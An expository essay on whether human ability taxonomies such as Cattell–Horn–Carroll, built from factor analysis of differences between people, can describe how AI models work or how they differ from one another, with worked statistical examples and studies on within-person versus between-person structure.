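# Why taxonomies of human individual differences may misdescribe machine cognition

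## How human ability taxonomies are made, and how they came to be used on AI

An ability taxonomy divides mental performance into abilities such as reasoning, memory and verbal knowledge. Psychologists have drawn up many for people. The most widely recognised is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) taxonomy, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has one general factor at the top, several broad abilities beneath it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow it.

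In the 2020s, researchers began to use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy of human abilities to describe and score AI systems. The taxonomy is based on individual differences, the ways members of a population differ from one another. Psychologists gave many tests to many people and grouped the tests whose scores rose and fell together. Critics argue that a taxonomy of how people differ need not describe how an AI model works or how models differ from one another. Defenders reply that the taxonomy classifies tasks, and that a task has the same requirements whether a person or a machine attempts it. Both positions depend on how psychologists infer abilities from test scores.

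### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest case there is only one factor. Put every test on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person's score on a test is then

score = loading × F + e

where F is the person's level on the factor and e is everything peculiar to that test, luck included. The loading is the strength with which the factor shows in the score. The method assumes that the e terms correlate neither with F nor with one another. Two tests can then correlate only through F, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

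Suppose that a test of matrix puzzles, a test of number series and a vocabulary test have loadings of .8, .7 and .6. Matrices and number series must correlate .8 × .7 = .56. Matrices and vocabulary must correlate .48, and number series and vocabulary .42. A psychologist starts at the other end, with the correlations, and works back to the loadings. To find the loading of the matrices test, multiply the two correlations that involve it and divide by the one that does not:

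(.56 × .48) / .42 = .64

The loadings of the other two tests cancel, which leaves the square of the loading for matrices. Its square root is .8. The same method gives .7 and .6 for the others. The squared loading is the share of the differences in scores (strictly, of their variance) that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for matrices and 36% for vocabulary.

Three tests cannot put the idea of a single factor at risk, because three loadings are enough to fit nearly any three positive correlations. With a fourth test the data can contradict it. Add a test of reading comprehension with a loading of .5. One factor now implies that reading correlates .40 with matrices, .35 with number series and .30 with vocabulary. Suppose that the people who took the tests produced these correlations instead:

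| | Matrices | Number series | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | .56 | | |
| Vocabulary | .48 | .42 | |
| Reading comprehension | .40 | .35 | .60 |

Five of the six correlations match the one-factor prediction. The two verbal tests, however, correlate .60 instead of the predicted .30, and no other set of four loadings fits all six correlations. (With one factor, .56 × .60 would have to equal .48 × .35, but the first product is twice the second.) People who do well on vocabulary do better on reading than their matrices and number-series scores would predict.

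The usual remedy is a second factor that only the verbal tests share. If vocabulary loads .85 on this verbal factor and reading loads .71, the two tests correlate .85 × .71, or .60. If the verbal factor in turn loads .71 on the general factor, vocabulary's general loading is .85 × .71, or .60, and reading's is .71 × .71, or .50. Both general loadings are the same as before, and the model now reproduces all six correlations. In CHC terms, the verbal factor is a broad ability. With dozens of tests, the analyst finds many small clusters, extracts a factor for each, and repeats the procedure on the correlations among those factors.

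The analyst has some choice in which model to use. The two verbal tests could load directly on the general factor, with a separate verbal factor accounting only for what remains. This bifactor model fits the table equally well. The number of factors to extract is also partly a choice. *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025) reanalyses a classic set of tests with different numbers of factors. With two, the tests divide into something like reasoning and acquired knowledge. A third factor separates out speed. With a fourth, visual processing splits off from reasoning, and with a fifth, speed divides into quick processing and fluent retrieval. The author found this encouraging because the splits match those in current CHC theory, and such consistency does count in the theory's favour. But it also means that the number of abilities depends on how finely the analyst chooses to divide them.

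Only the correlations enter the calculation. Nothing about how any person went about solving a puzzle goes in.

### From Spearman to CHC

The method began with the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 analysed correlations among scores on school-like tests. He found that one general factor, plus something specific to each test, accounted for the correlations quite well. Researchers have continued to find that scores on practically any two cognitive tests correlate positively across people. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the general factor they extract from it g. According to Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, g accounts for 30 to 70% of the between-person variance in any test score, which corresponds to loadings of roughly .55 to .84. Psychologists still disagree about why the manifold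 exists.

In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and found narrower factors, which he called primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Later analysts showed that this finding, which at first seemed to refute Spearman's, is compatible with it if the factors form a hierarchy, as in the example above. A score can then reflect a general, a group and a specific factor at once. During the Second World War the US Army Air Force built more tests, covering every mental function its psychologists could think of, from foresight to mechanical judgement.

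Horn and Cattell proposed two general factors in 1966. Fluid intelligence (Gf) is reasoning about new problems with little help from prior learning. Crystallised intelligence (Gc) is knowledge and skill picked up from schooling and culture. The two correlate highly, but fluid ability peaks at an earlier age. Horn later extended the list to eight broad abilities, including short-term memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing.

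In a 1993 book, Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and arranged the results in three layers, or strata, with g at the top, eight broad abilities below it and about 70 narrow ones at the base. Although Carroll reanalysed the datasets in a uniform way, Kyllonen notes that he matched factors from different studies mainly by informed but subjective judgement of how far their content overlapped.

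The merger of the two schemes owed a good deal to test publishing. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023), who worked with both Horn and Carroll on a commercial battery called the Woodcock–Johnson tests, compares the merger to an arranged marriage. He reports that in 1999 Richard Woodcock, the battery's lead author, persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label because two batteries then in preparation at one publisher needed a common name for the theory behind them.

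In the resulting tree, g is at the top, and broad abilities such as fluid reasoning are below it. Fluid reasoning includes narrow abilities such as induction, which is working out a rule from examples. Psychologists measure induction with tests such as Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker has to find the rule that governs a grid of figures and apply it. Another broad ability, broad visual perception, includes spatial visualisation, for which a typical test is to imagine folding a sheet of paper. The number of broad abilities has kept growing. A recent version of CHC has 17, three of them unconfirmed, and according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, leading CHC researchers think the evidence may support as many as 20.

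### Disputes within psychology

The theorists behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) name disagreed about g, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Horn denied that g is an ability and regarded it as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought that g might well reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, but conceded in later papers that it could be a "mathematical artifact". Cattell preferred a few general capacities to a single one. McGrew reports that Horn and Carroll were both unhappy with a label that suggested they had come to agree, and recommends the plural "CHC theories".

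Researchers also dispute the broad abilities in the middle of the hierarchy. In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) object to CHC interpretations of published tests, which treat the part-scores of a battery as measures of distinct broad abilities. Kyllonen, summarizing this and other critiques from the same year, lists the objections that CHC includes too many abilities with too little replication, and that g often explains more of the variance in a score than the broad ability does. If so, a profile of strengths and weaknesses across broad abilities is often less meaningful than it looks, because the separate scores mostly reflect g. A rival hierarchy, with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors under g, fits some datasets slightly better than CHC. Wendy Johnson, who helped develop it, does not think it captures the real divisions between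 abilities either, because in her view factor analysis can return only what researchers put into it.

Critics also call the evidence circular, because the Woodcock–Johnson tests were designed using the theory and data from them were then used to confirm it. McGrew accepts this criticism of the early years but considers it moot now. He cites an analysis of more than 3,900 people who took tests from six batteries, which supported the CHC classification of 65 of the 66 tests. This is respectable evidence that the groupings recur in people, at least for tests from the established batteries, but it does not settle what g is.

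### From intelligence tests to AI

Kyllonen's chapter, which the OECD published as part of a project on AI and future skills, is an early case for applying human ability taxonomies to machines. Their main attraction was that they gave a reason, based on a century of research, for choosing particular tasks to test an AI system. Kyllonen did not want to carry everything over, though. Human tests of processing speed are mostly easy questions answered under time pressure, and Kyllonen could not see what they would reveal about a computer. Tests of memory for arbitrary strings and of auditory discrimination also seemed of little use. Kyllonen did think emotional intelligence and collaboration were worth adding.

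The most prominent attempt came in October 2025, when Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the many co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and McGrew himself. By their definition, a system counts as AGI once its thinking is at least as versatile and as proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable they derive ten domains from the broad abilities of CHC:

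- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, their name for fluid reasoning
- working memory, which is holding and manipulating information in active attention
- long-term memory storage, which is learning new things and keeping them
- long-term memory retrieval, which includes not making things up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10% of a total score, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The points within a domain are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives four points to induction, two each to deduction and theory of mind (working out what someone else believes), and one each to planning and adaptation. Adaptation is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard clinical task in which the test-taker infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. Some entries, such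 as the generation of short videos and the naturalness of a synthesised voice, have no counterpart in tests for people. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

The definition is a list of task specifications with sample questions, without a fixed dataset. Anyone may grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This partly protects the definition against companies that train their models on the test questions, but it also means that two graders may arrive at different scores.

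Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition of general intelligence on humans because humans are the only existing example of it. They chose CHC because they consider it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and because almost all major clinical tests have come to follow it. They also wanted narrow tests, since strength in one ability may mask weakness in another on a broad, realistic task. For example, a language model that retains nothing between conversations can seem to have a memory if its user pastes in the whole history each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Narrow tests are meant to expose them and to show whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have".

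Most of this argument is about people. It makes CHC a sensible source for a checklist of what an educated adult can do, which the definition of AGI requires. But the ten domains come from CHC, not from an analysis of which scores rise and fall together across AI systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten domains equally to favour breadth, and they accept that other schemes could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they advise reporting the full profile. The totals depend on which domains are counted and how they are weighted. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, both with zero for memory storage. Leaving out working memory, memory storage, auditory processing and speed, roughly the domains that Kyllonen doubted were useful for machines, and rescaling the other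 six to 100 raises GPT-4 to about 37% and GPT-5 to about 73%.

Other papers on AI have also drawn on CHC but weighted or grouped its domains differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) contains a measure of generality that takes its domains from CHC but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reduce the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues to two, fluid and crystallised, for a mathematical model of how AI use might change human thinking.

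In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind object that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose ten faculties, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which include attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would place each system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults. So even researchers dissatisfied with the CHC version still use a human template. None of these schemes has won general acceptance. In September 2026, after prominent industry figures had declared that AGI was here, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests and noted that the field has no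 generally accepted one.

Researchers often report such scores in language that suggests more than a checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues write of deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery" and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. On the project's website, they group the ten domains under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output, which reads like a diagram of a working system. Burnell and colleagues are more guarded and say that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

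Applying a human ability taxonomy to AI raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the taxonomy describes how a model works, so that a low score for "working memory" indicates a weakness in a distinct part or process inside the model. The second is whether it describes how models differ, so that scores on the same abilities would rise and fall together across a large number of models as they do across people.

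## Why differences between people do not show how one mind works

The critics' first argument is that test scores can fall into clear groups across a population without each person's mind having the same divisions. If CHC does not describe how a single human mind works, its long record in psychology is no reason to treat it as a list of the components of any other kind of mind.

### What everyone shares leaves no trace

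A factor accounts for variance in scores, so factor analysis cannot detect anything that all the test-takers have to the same degree. Suppose everyone could hold exactly four items in working memory. Solving a matrix puzzle might depend entirely on that capacity, and a head injury that halved it might make the puzzles impossible. Factor analysis would still find no working-memory factor, because everyone tested would have the same amount of working memory.

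A factor can also appear because of a difference that has nothing to do with reasoning. In a class where some children need glasses but don't have them, scores on tests with small print will correlate, producing an eyesight factor. If those children get glasses, the factor disappears, although no child reasons differently. The factors therefore depend on who takes the tests as well as on what the tests require.

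Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, make this point using truth conditions, the circumstances that would make a statement true. The statement that genes account for 80% of the differences in height can be true only of a group of many people of different heights, so it is meaningless, rather than false, when applied to one person. We cannot say that 1.6 metres of a two-metre-tall man's height come from his genes and the rest from his diet. If an epidemic killed everyone but him, he would be as tall as before, but height would no longer have a heritability. Likewise, if g accounts for half of the variance in vocabulary scores, it does not follow that half of anyone's vocabulary comes from g.

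Some defenders of g agree. Arthur Jensen wrote in 2002 that a psychology of intelligence could in theory rest on the study of one person, just as Hermann Ebbinghaus had discovered laws of memory with a single subject. Jensen added that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1". Yet psychologists have sometimes treated g as something inside each person. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues cite a proposal that g is a single mental mechanism that evolved to solve a particular type of problem. They also cite interviews in which Jensen treated a person's g as a cause of that person's success at work.

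*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes an imaginary Albert Einstein answering a test item that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. Perception, memory and insight are all part of this process, but general intelligence is not a further step in it. The factor model supports only a comparison between people, namely that someone lower on the factor would probably have got fewer items right. "Einstein got it right because he is so intelligent" is therefore not an account of what went on in his head, although it sounds like one.

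Making one person taller has the same effect as the height difference between two people. Einstein could reach the same shelf as a taller man if he wore platform shoes. Nobody has shown that intelligence also works this way.

The Einstein story is a stronger objection to g than to the rest of CHC. Working memory, one of the abilities in the taxonomy, does appear in the story. The existence of a working-memory factor would not have been enough to justify including it, but psychologists have other grounds, such as experiments on how people remember and forget.

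### Between-person and within-person structure

Psychologists can ask how scores vary together across many people, or how they vary together in one person over time. These are the between-person and the within-person structure, and they can point in opposite directions. von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, give the example of typing, to which one might attach numbers like these:

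| | At usual speed | When hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 words a minute, 8 errors | 35 words a minute, 10 errors |
| Clerk | 50 words a minute, 5 errors | 55 words a minute, 7 errors |
| Professional | 70 words a minute, 2 errors | 75 words a minute, 4 errors |

In either column, the faster typists make fewer errors, because skill improves both speed and accuracy. But each typist makes more errors when typing faster, as any row shows. Someone who saw only the first column might wrongly conclude that a typist could make fewer errors by speeding up.

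A little algebra shows how this comes about. A person's score on a given day is that person's own average plus the day's deviation from it. If psychologists test many people once, and the deviations have nothing to do with the averages, then the covariance of two tests (their correlation before it is put on a common scale) has two parts:

covariance across people = covariance of people's averages + average covariance of their daily deviations

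Suppose that people's averages on each of two tests have a variance of 9, and that the averages on the two tests have a covariance of 7.2. Each person's daily deviations from those averages have a variance of 1 on each test and a covariance of −0.5. The correlation across people on a single day is then (7.2 − 0.5) / (9 + 1), or .67. Scores are positively correlated across the population even though each person tends to do worse on one test on days when they do better on the other.

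Peter Molenaar, a psychologist who works on statistical methods, used simulations to show how much the structure of differences between people can differ from the structure within each person. In a 1997 study described by Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, Molenaar and two co-authors simulated a population in which each person's scores over time had a different structure. The number of factors ranged from one to four, and the loadings and amount of error also varied from person to person. When the researchers analysed the differences between these people in the usual way, a single factor was enough to fit them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden say that one or two factors were enough in simulations of the same kind.

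Most members of that population did not have one factor, and those who did had loadings that did not match those from the population analysis. In a later simulation, Molenaar gave each person two scores, one on the population's factor and one derived from that person's own record over time. The two sets of scores correlated weakly, and in some cases negatively.

We also cannot infer the structure of differences between people from the structure within each person. Ellen Hamaker and colleagues showed that even when everyone has the same single-factor structure, the between-person structure can be arbitrarily complex, depending on how people's averages are distributed.

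Molenaar's simulation shows that an excellent fit across people is compatible with almost any structure within them, though it cannot show how many real people are like the simulated ones. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues conclude that the strength of the evidence from a between-person factor for a structure within persons is "nil". They are right if the only evidence is the model's fit. Someone who thinks that all human minds are built alike may still expect the two structures to agree, but they need grounds other than the factor analysis.

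### When a structure does carry over

A between-person structure holds within each person only under strict conditions. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues set out three, each adding to the one before.

*Local homogeneity* means that every person's scores over time have the same measurement structure, with the same number of factors and the same tests loading on them to the same degree. Molenaar's simulated population violated this condition. The ordinary factor model does not imply local homogeneity, and fitting the model does not test for it.

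*Measurement invariance* requires that two people's average scores on a test differ only because they differ in the ability that the test measures. Two people might have equally good memories, but one does better on a memory test with numbers because their school drilled mental arithmetic. Such differences can add factors to the population that no individual has. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues conjecture that if local homogeneity and measurement invariance both hold, the number of factors and the loadings will be the same for the person as for the population. The factors' variances and the correlations between factors may still differ.

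A complete match requires *ergodicity*, a concept that Molenaar brought to psychology from thermodynamics, as MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology* explains. In an ergodic process, following one member for a very long time gives the same statistics as observing a very large number of members at once. Every member must obey the same laws of change, and each member's statistical properties, such as its average, must stay constant over time. Gas molecules come close to meeting these conditions, but people do not. If a fifth of the population scores above some mark on an intelligence test, ergodicity implies that each person would score above it a fifth of the time. Any lasting difference between people violates ergodicity, and so does learning.

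Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, concluded that population analyses rarely apply to individuals. For intelligence, though, the failure of ergodicity proves little, because psychologists designed the tests to find lasting differences between people, and ergodicity could not hold given such differences. Asking whether the weaker conditions hold is more informative, since they are enough for the taxonomy itself (which abilities there are and which tests belong to them) to apply to individuals.

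The standard factor model treats a person's ability as constant and attributes any change between sittings to error. If that were true, one person's scores over time would not correlate, and there would be no within-person factors to find. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden call such an ability "locally irrelevant", meaning that it distinguishes people from one another but has no effect within any of them. Other attributes, possibly including arousal, might have the same structure within every person as between people, and still others might have a different structure in different people. In 2003 they found it slightly embarrassing that psychologists could not say which of these descriptions fitted intelligence.

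### A hundred days of tests

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, compared these structures in real people. Over about six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 each came to a laboratory in Berlin for about 100 daily sessions. They did the same nine tasks at each session. Three tested perceptual speed, such as judging whether two strings of digits were identical. Three tested episodic memory, such as recalling a list of words in order. The other three tested working memory, such as keeping four digits in mind while adding to and subtracting from them. Typical reasoning puzzles are not suited to a hundred repetitions, so the researchers relied on working memory, which correlates closely with reasoning.

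For each participant, Schmiedek and colleagues calculated how the nine tasks correlated across days. They compared these correlations with the correlations across people, using tests taken before the daily sessions began. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount of information lost when one set of correlations replaces another. It is zero if the two sets are identical. As reference points, they also compared the real between-person correlations with two artificial versions, one without a general factor and one in which the three abilities were a single ability.

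| Compared with the between-person correlations | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Three unrelated abilities, no g | 0.80 |
| One person's data, if the two structures were the same (chance alone) | 0.85 |
| One person's data, actual average | 5.90 |
| A single ability in place of three | 11.36 |

Removing g from the between-person structure changes it far less than replacing it with a typical participant's structure. Every participant's structure differed from the between-person structure by more than chance could explain. The participants also differed from one another, by 6.84 on average. Some departed from the population most on speed tasks, others on one or other kind of memory.

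The general factor was weaker within persons than between them. Schmiedek and colleagues measured how evenly the nine tasks shared in the main dimension of variation, on a scale where 3 means that all of them shared equally. The figure was 2.93 between persons and averaged 2.08 within persons. Part of the within-person figure came from practice, which improved scores on many tasks together over the months and so looked like g. When the researchers removed these long-term trends, the figure fell to 1.06. They also used the between-person correlations to predict a person's score on one task from that person's other scores on the same day. With the trends removed, the predictions for almost all the tasks were no better than guessing the person's usual score.

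The between-person structure shifted by 4.15 from the first tests to the last, probably because practice changed what the tasks measured. This shift does not explain the mismatch, because the within-person structures were even further from the later tests (9.77) than from the earlier ones. The finding is limited to young adults and to nine tasks that cover only a small part of CHC.

A more basic limit is that daily changes in performance may reflect mood and effort more than the organisation of the mind. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that on a stressful day participants may have kept up their effort on the tasks they liked and neglected the others. A within-person factor also summarises only variation, so it misses whatever stayed constant in a person over the six months. The study gives good evidence that between-person structure cannot stand in for within-person structure, but neither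 directly shows how the mind is organised.

The structure of differences between people does partly match the structure of variation within a person. When Schmiedek and colleagues averaged the within-person correlations over all participants, a hierarchy with three abilities and a general factor still fitted them well. Von Oertzen and colleagues reanalysed the same data to look for dimensions that mattered about equally at both levels. They rated each dimension on a scale from 1, for one found only between people, to −1, for one found only within them. After they removed trends, three of the nine dimensions scored close to zero. The dimension that resembled g had the highest score, but at 0.31 it was well below 1. The dimension with the lowest score contrasted numerical speed with verbal speed, because participants tended to be slow with letters on days when they were quick with numbers.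 Von Oertzen and colleagues estimate that about half of the structure at each level was also present at the other.

### Different mechanisms, the same correlations

Even a perfect match between the two levels would not show what produces the correlations. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson recognized this by 1916, when he published two tables of correlations, one of which he had constructed without any general factor. The tables differed by only .016 on average, and a researcher would have had to test more than 1,000 people to get the sampling error close to that size. According to the history *A gaggle of g's*, Thomson had begun with dice. He went on to develop a theory in which each test samples a large stock of mental elements, or "bonds".

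The arithmetic is simple. Let the mind have 100 elements, and let people differ on each of them independently, so that being well endowed with one says nothing about the others. A test draws on 50 elements at random, and the score is their sum. A second test also draws 50 at random. On average, half of its elements will be among those that the first test used, so the two tests share 25. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test:

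25 / 50 = .5

The overlap will vary between pairs of tests, but it will nearly always lie between 20 and 30, which gives correlations from .4 to .6. Every pair of tests correlates positively, so factor analysis will extract a strong general factor, even though the model contains only unrelated elements and no general ability.

Tests need not be equally broad. If one test draws on a share *p* of all the elements and another on a share *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*. This is the same as the one-factor formula, with √*p* and √*q* in place of the loadings. Loadings of .8 for matrix puzzles, .7 for number series and .6 for vocabulary could therefore equally mean that all three tests reflect one ability to different degrees or, in Thomson's model, that they draw on 64, 49 and 36 of the mind's 100 elements.

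Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the theory in a modern form. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, showed how to fit it to data and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, although the two imply radically different accounts of the brain. Thomson's model can still give each person an overall score, but that score is a total of the things it adds up and does not cause them.

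Thomson may well have been wrong about the brain. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, thought so because of evidence that at least some verbal functions are anatomically or functionally independent. If two tests use separate parts of the brain and their scores still correlate, shared elements cannot fully explain the correlation. This hardly affects the critics' argument, since one coherent alternative is enough to show that the correlations do not require a general ability.

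In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments enlarges one's vocabulary. In a simple version with two abilities, each settles at a level equal to its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. Even if the natural limits are unrelated across people, the adult abilities will correlate at .55. On this account, g is an index of how well the whole system has developed and has no causal role of its own. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, object that mutualism puts all abilities on one level and so does not capture the hierarchy that psychologists find.

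Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's theory but gives a special role to executive processes, such as keeping one's attention on the goal. Nearly all tests require these processes, while only some require verbal or spatial ones. Executive processes can act as a bottleneck, so a person who loses track of a spatial puzzle will fail it no matter how good their spatial skills are. Scores correlate because so many tests depend on the same few executive processes.

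All these theories assume that the same mechanism operates in everyone, but even that assumption may be too strong. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues compare g to the racing ability of a mixed collection of cars, bicycles and horse-drawn carriages. Vehicles that do well on one track will generally do well on others, so a single factor would fit the results, and it would reflect real differences in speed. But no single mechanism produces racing ability in all the vehicles, since cars have engines, bicycles have pedals and carriages have horses.

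Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues use chess as their human example. The Elo rating places players on a single scale according to their results, and it predicts fairly well who will beat whom. In a 2001 study, researchers recorded brain activity in the seconds after a computer opponent moved. Activity was mainly in the temporal lobes for intermediate players and mainly in the frontal lobes for experts. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues take this to mean that stronger players increasingly remember positions that weaker players have to work out. The players' ratings would be the same whether or not this interpretation is correct.

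### What the factors are still good for

The predictive success of g does not show that it describes how one mind works. Godman and Bellander summarise that success in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*. Intelligence at age 11 accounts for between 20 and 60% of the variance in school results at 16, depending on the subject. Intelligence also predicts job performance, the occupations people reach and, if measured in youth, their risk of dying. A statistical accident would not predict all this, but each of these is a prediction about who will do better than whom. A between-person factor should support such predictions, just as racing ability would predict the results of next week's race.

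Godman and Bellander, who are sympathetic to both sides, see a dilemma. If psychologists accept any category that predicts well, g is among the best they have. But if they want categories based on something inside each person, the research behind g has not identified one. Studies that follow individuals over time might, but they have so far produced few findings that generalise from one person to another.

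Working memory gives better evidence of continuity between differences among people and variation within a person. In the Berlin study, its factor was statistically identical to the general factor both between people and, on average, within them. Even van der Maas and colleagues, who deny that g is a cause, allow that working-memory capacity may rest on specific brain processes. Perceptual speed, however, had a modest loading of .27 on the general factor between people and practically none (−.06) within people after trends were removed. The working-memory tasks themselves shared little of their day-to-day variation. One ability may well apply both to differences between people and to variation within a person without the rest of the taxonomy doing so.

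The most constructive reply comes from one of the critics. In *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) accept that one cannot infer a process from a correlation between people, but they point out that comparing people has taught researchers a good deal about what happens inside them, including that smoking causes cancer. They propose starting with a theory of the process in one person, stated precisely enough to run on a computer. Researchers can then simulate many people with different starting points and check the resulting correlations across people and patterns over time against real data. Wrong correlations count against a theory, even though many other theories could produce the right ones.

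Their example is panic disorder. In an early version of the theory, everyone who had panic attacks also developed persistent worry and began to avoid things. A large survey showed that some people have only occasional attacks, without the worry or avoidance. The theorists therefore added a component to the theory, a person's belief that they can cope with a threat without fleeing. In this case, evidence about how people differ helped correct a theory about what happens within a person.

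The groupings in human ability taxonomies are still facts about populations. They have practical uses, and any theory of the individual mind will have to reproduce them. The critics have shown that a factor is not evidence of something like g or fluid reasoning in a person's head, but they have not shown that no such thing exists. To choose between Spearman's theory and its rivals, psychologists need observations that fit some of these theories better than others. For instance, if abilities correlate because they help one another grow, the correlations should build up during childhood, whereas Thomson's overlapping elements could produce them from the start.

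## What changes when the test-takers are machines

The critics' second argument is that a structure can hold in one population and fail in another, and AI models are an unusual population. Even if CHC described every person's mind, it would still be a finding about people, because people took the tests.

### How a sample of models differs from a sample of people

Factor analysis treats each test-taker as a separate piece of evidence. Testing a second person adds something to what the first has shown, because strangers in a psychologist's sample grew up in different homes and went to different schools. Language models, however, often share most of their history. Companies train them on much the same text from the web, and many models are modified copies of others. Developers often start with a base model, which has been through the long and expensive first stage of training, and fine-tune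 it by training it a little further on chosen data. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them descended from very few base models.

Relatives add little evidence, and survey statisticians have a formula for how little. If a sample of *n* consists of families of *m* members each, and scores within a family correlate at *r*, then for estimating an average the sample is worth

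n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent cases. Suppose that the 4,500 models come from 50 base models, with 90 descendants each, and that scores within a family correlate at .8. They are then worth about 62 independent models. Correlations between tests suffer in a similar way, so an analyst who counts 4,500 cases will be far too confident in the factors.

Models from the same family tend to respond alike. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and found that their responses clustered by family. The families also grew more alike over time, so even models from rival companies may be becoming less independent. Some researchers check whether shared lineage affects their results. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a small study of how well models' confidence matches their performance,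 repeated its analysis without one model that shared a lineage with another. The main findings held, but the seven remaining models came from only five lineages.

It is unclear what counts as one test-taker when a model takes the test, a question psychologists don't face when they test people. Sühr and colleagues describe some researchers who treat each model as an individual, others who treat a single model as a population and each of its answers as a sample from that population, and others who instruct a model to play many different people.

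Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so release date can make scores on different tests correlate, just as age makes shoe size correlate with vocabulary in a sample of children aged 4 to 14. The effect of release date is hard to isolate. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how unusual models' answers were when they had to choose a single word. Across 58 models from six developers, later releases gave less unusual answers than earlier ones from the same developer, with a correlation of −.27. But release order was correlated with model size. Once the analysis separated small models from flagships, the correlation shrank to −.12, which could easily be due to chance.

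Finally, developers can tune models to the tests. If some companies train their models heavily for a group of maths tests and others do not, scores on those tests will correlate across models. The resulting factor would reflect the companies' training choices, much as the eyesight factor in a classroom reflects who has glasses.

### Abilities that come and go

The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, say the factors can be trusted only if the population is stable and the tests are diverse. They think both conditions are much harder to meet with AI than with people. The structure of human abilities changes little over time, whereas developers keep replacing models with more capable ones.

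A hypothetical example with three generations of four models each shows why that matters. The table gives their percentage scores on three tests, always listing each generation's four models in the same order.

| | Multiplication | Division | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 45, 35, 35, 45 |
| Second generation | 10, 40, 60, 90 | 20, 30, 70, 80 | 65, 55, 55, 65 |
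| Third generation | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 85, 75, 75, 85 |

No model in the first generation can do arithmetic, so the tests yield no arithmetic factor. In the second generation, multiplication and division correlate .94 with each other and not at all with general knowledge, and an arithmetic factor appears. In the third generation, every model is perfect at arithmetic, and the factor disappears. If the fourth generation includes some cheap phone-based models that are bad at arithmetic, the factor will return, even if the models that were already good at it haven't changed.

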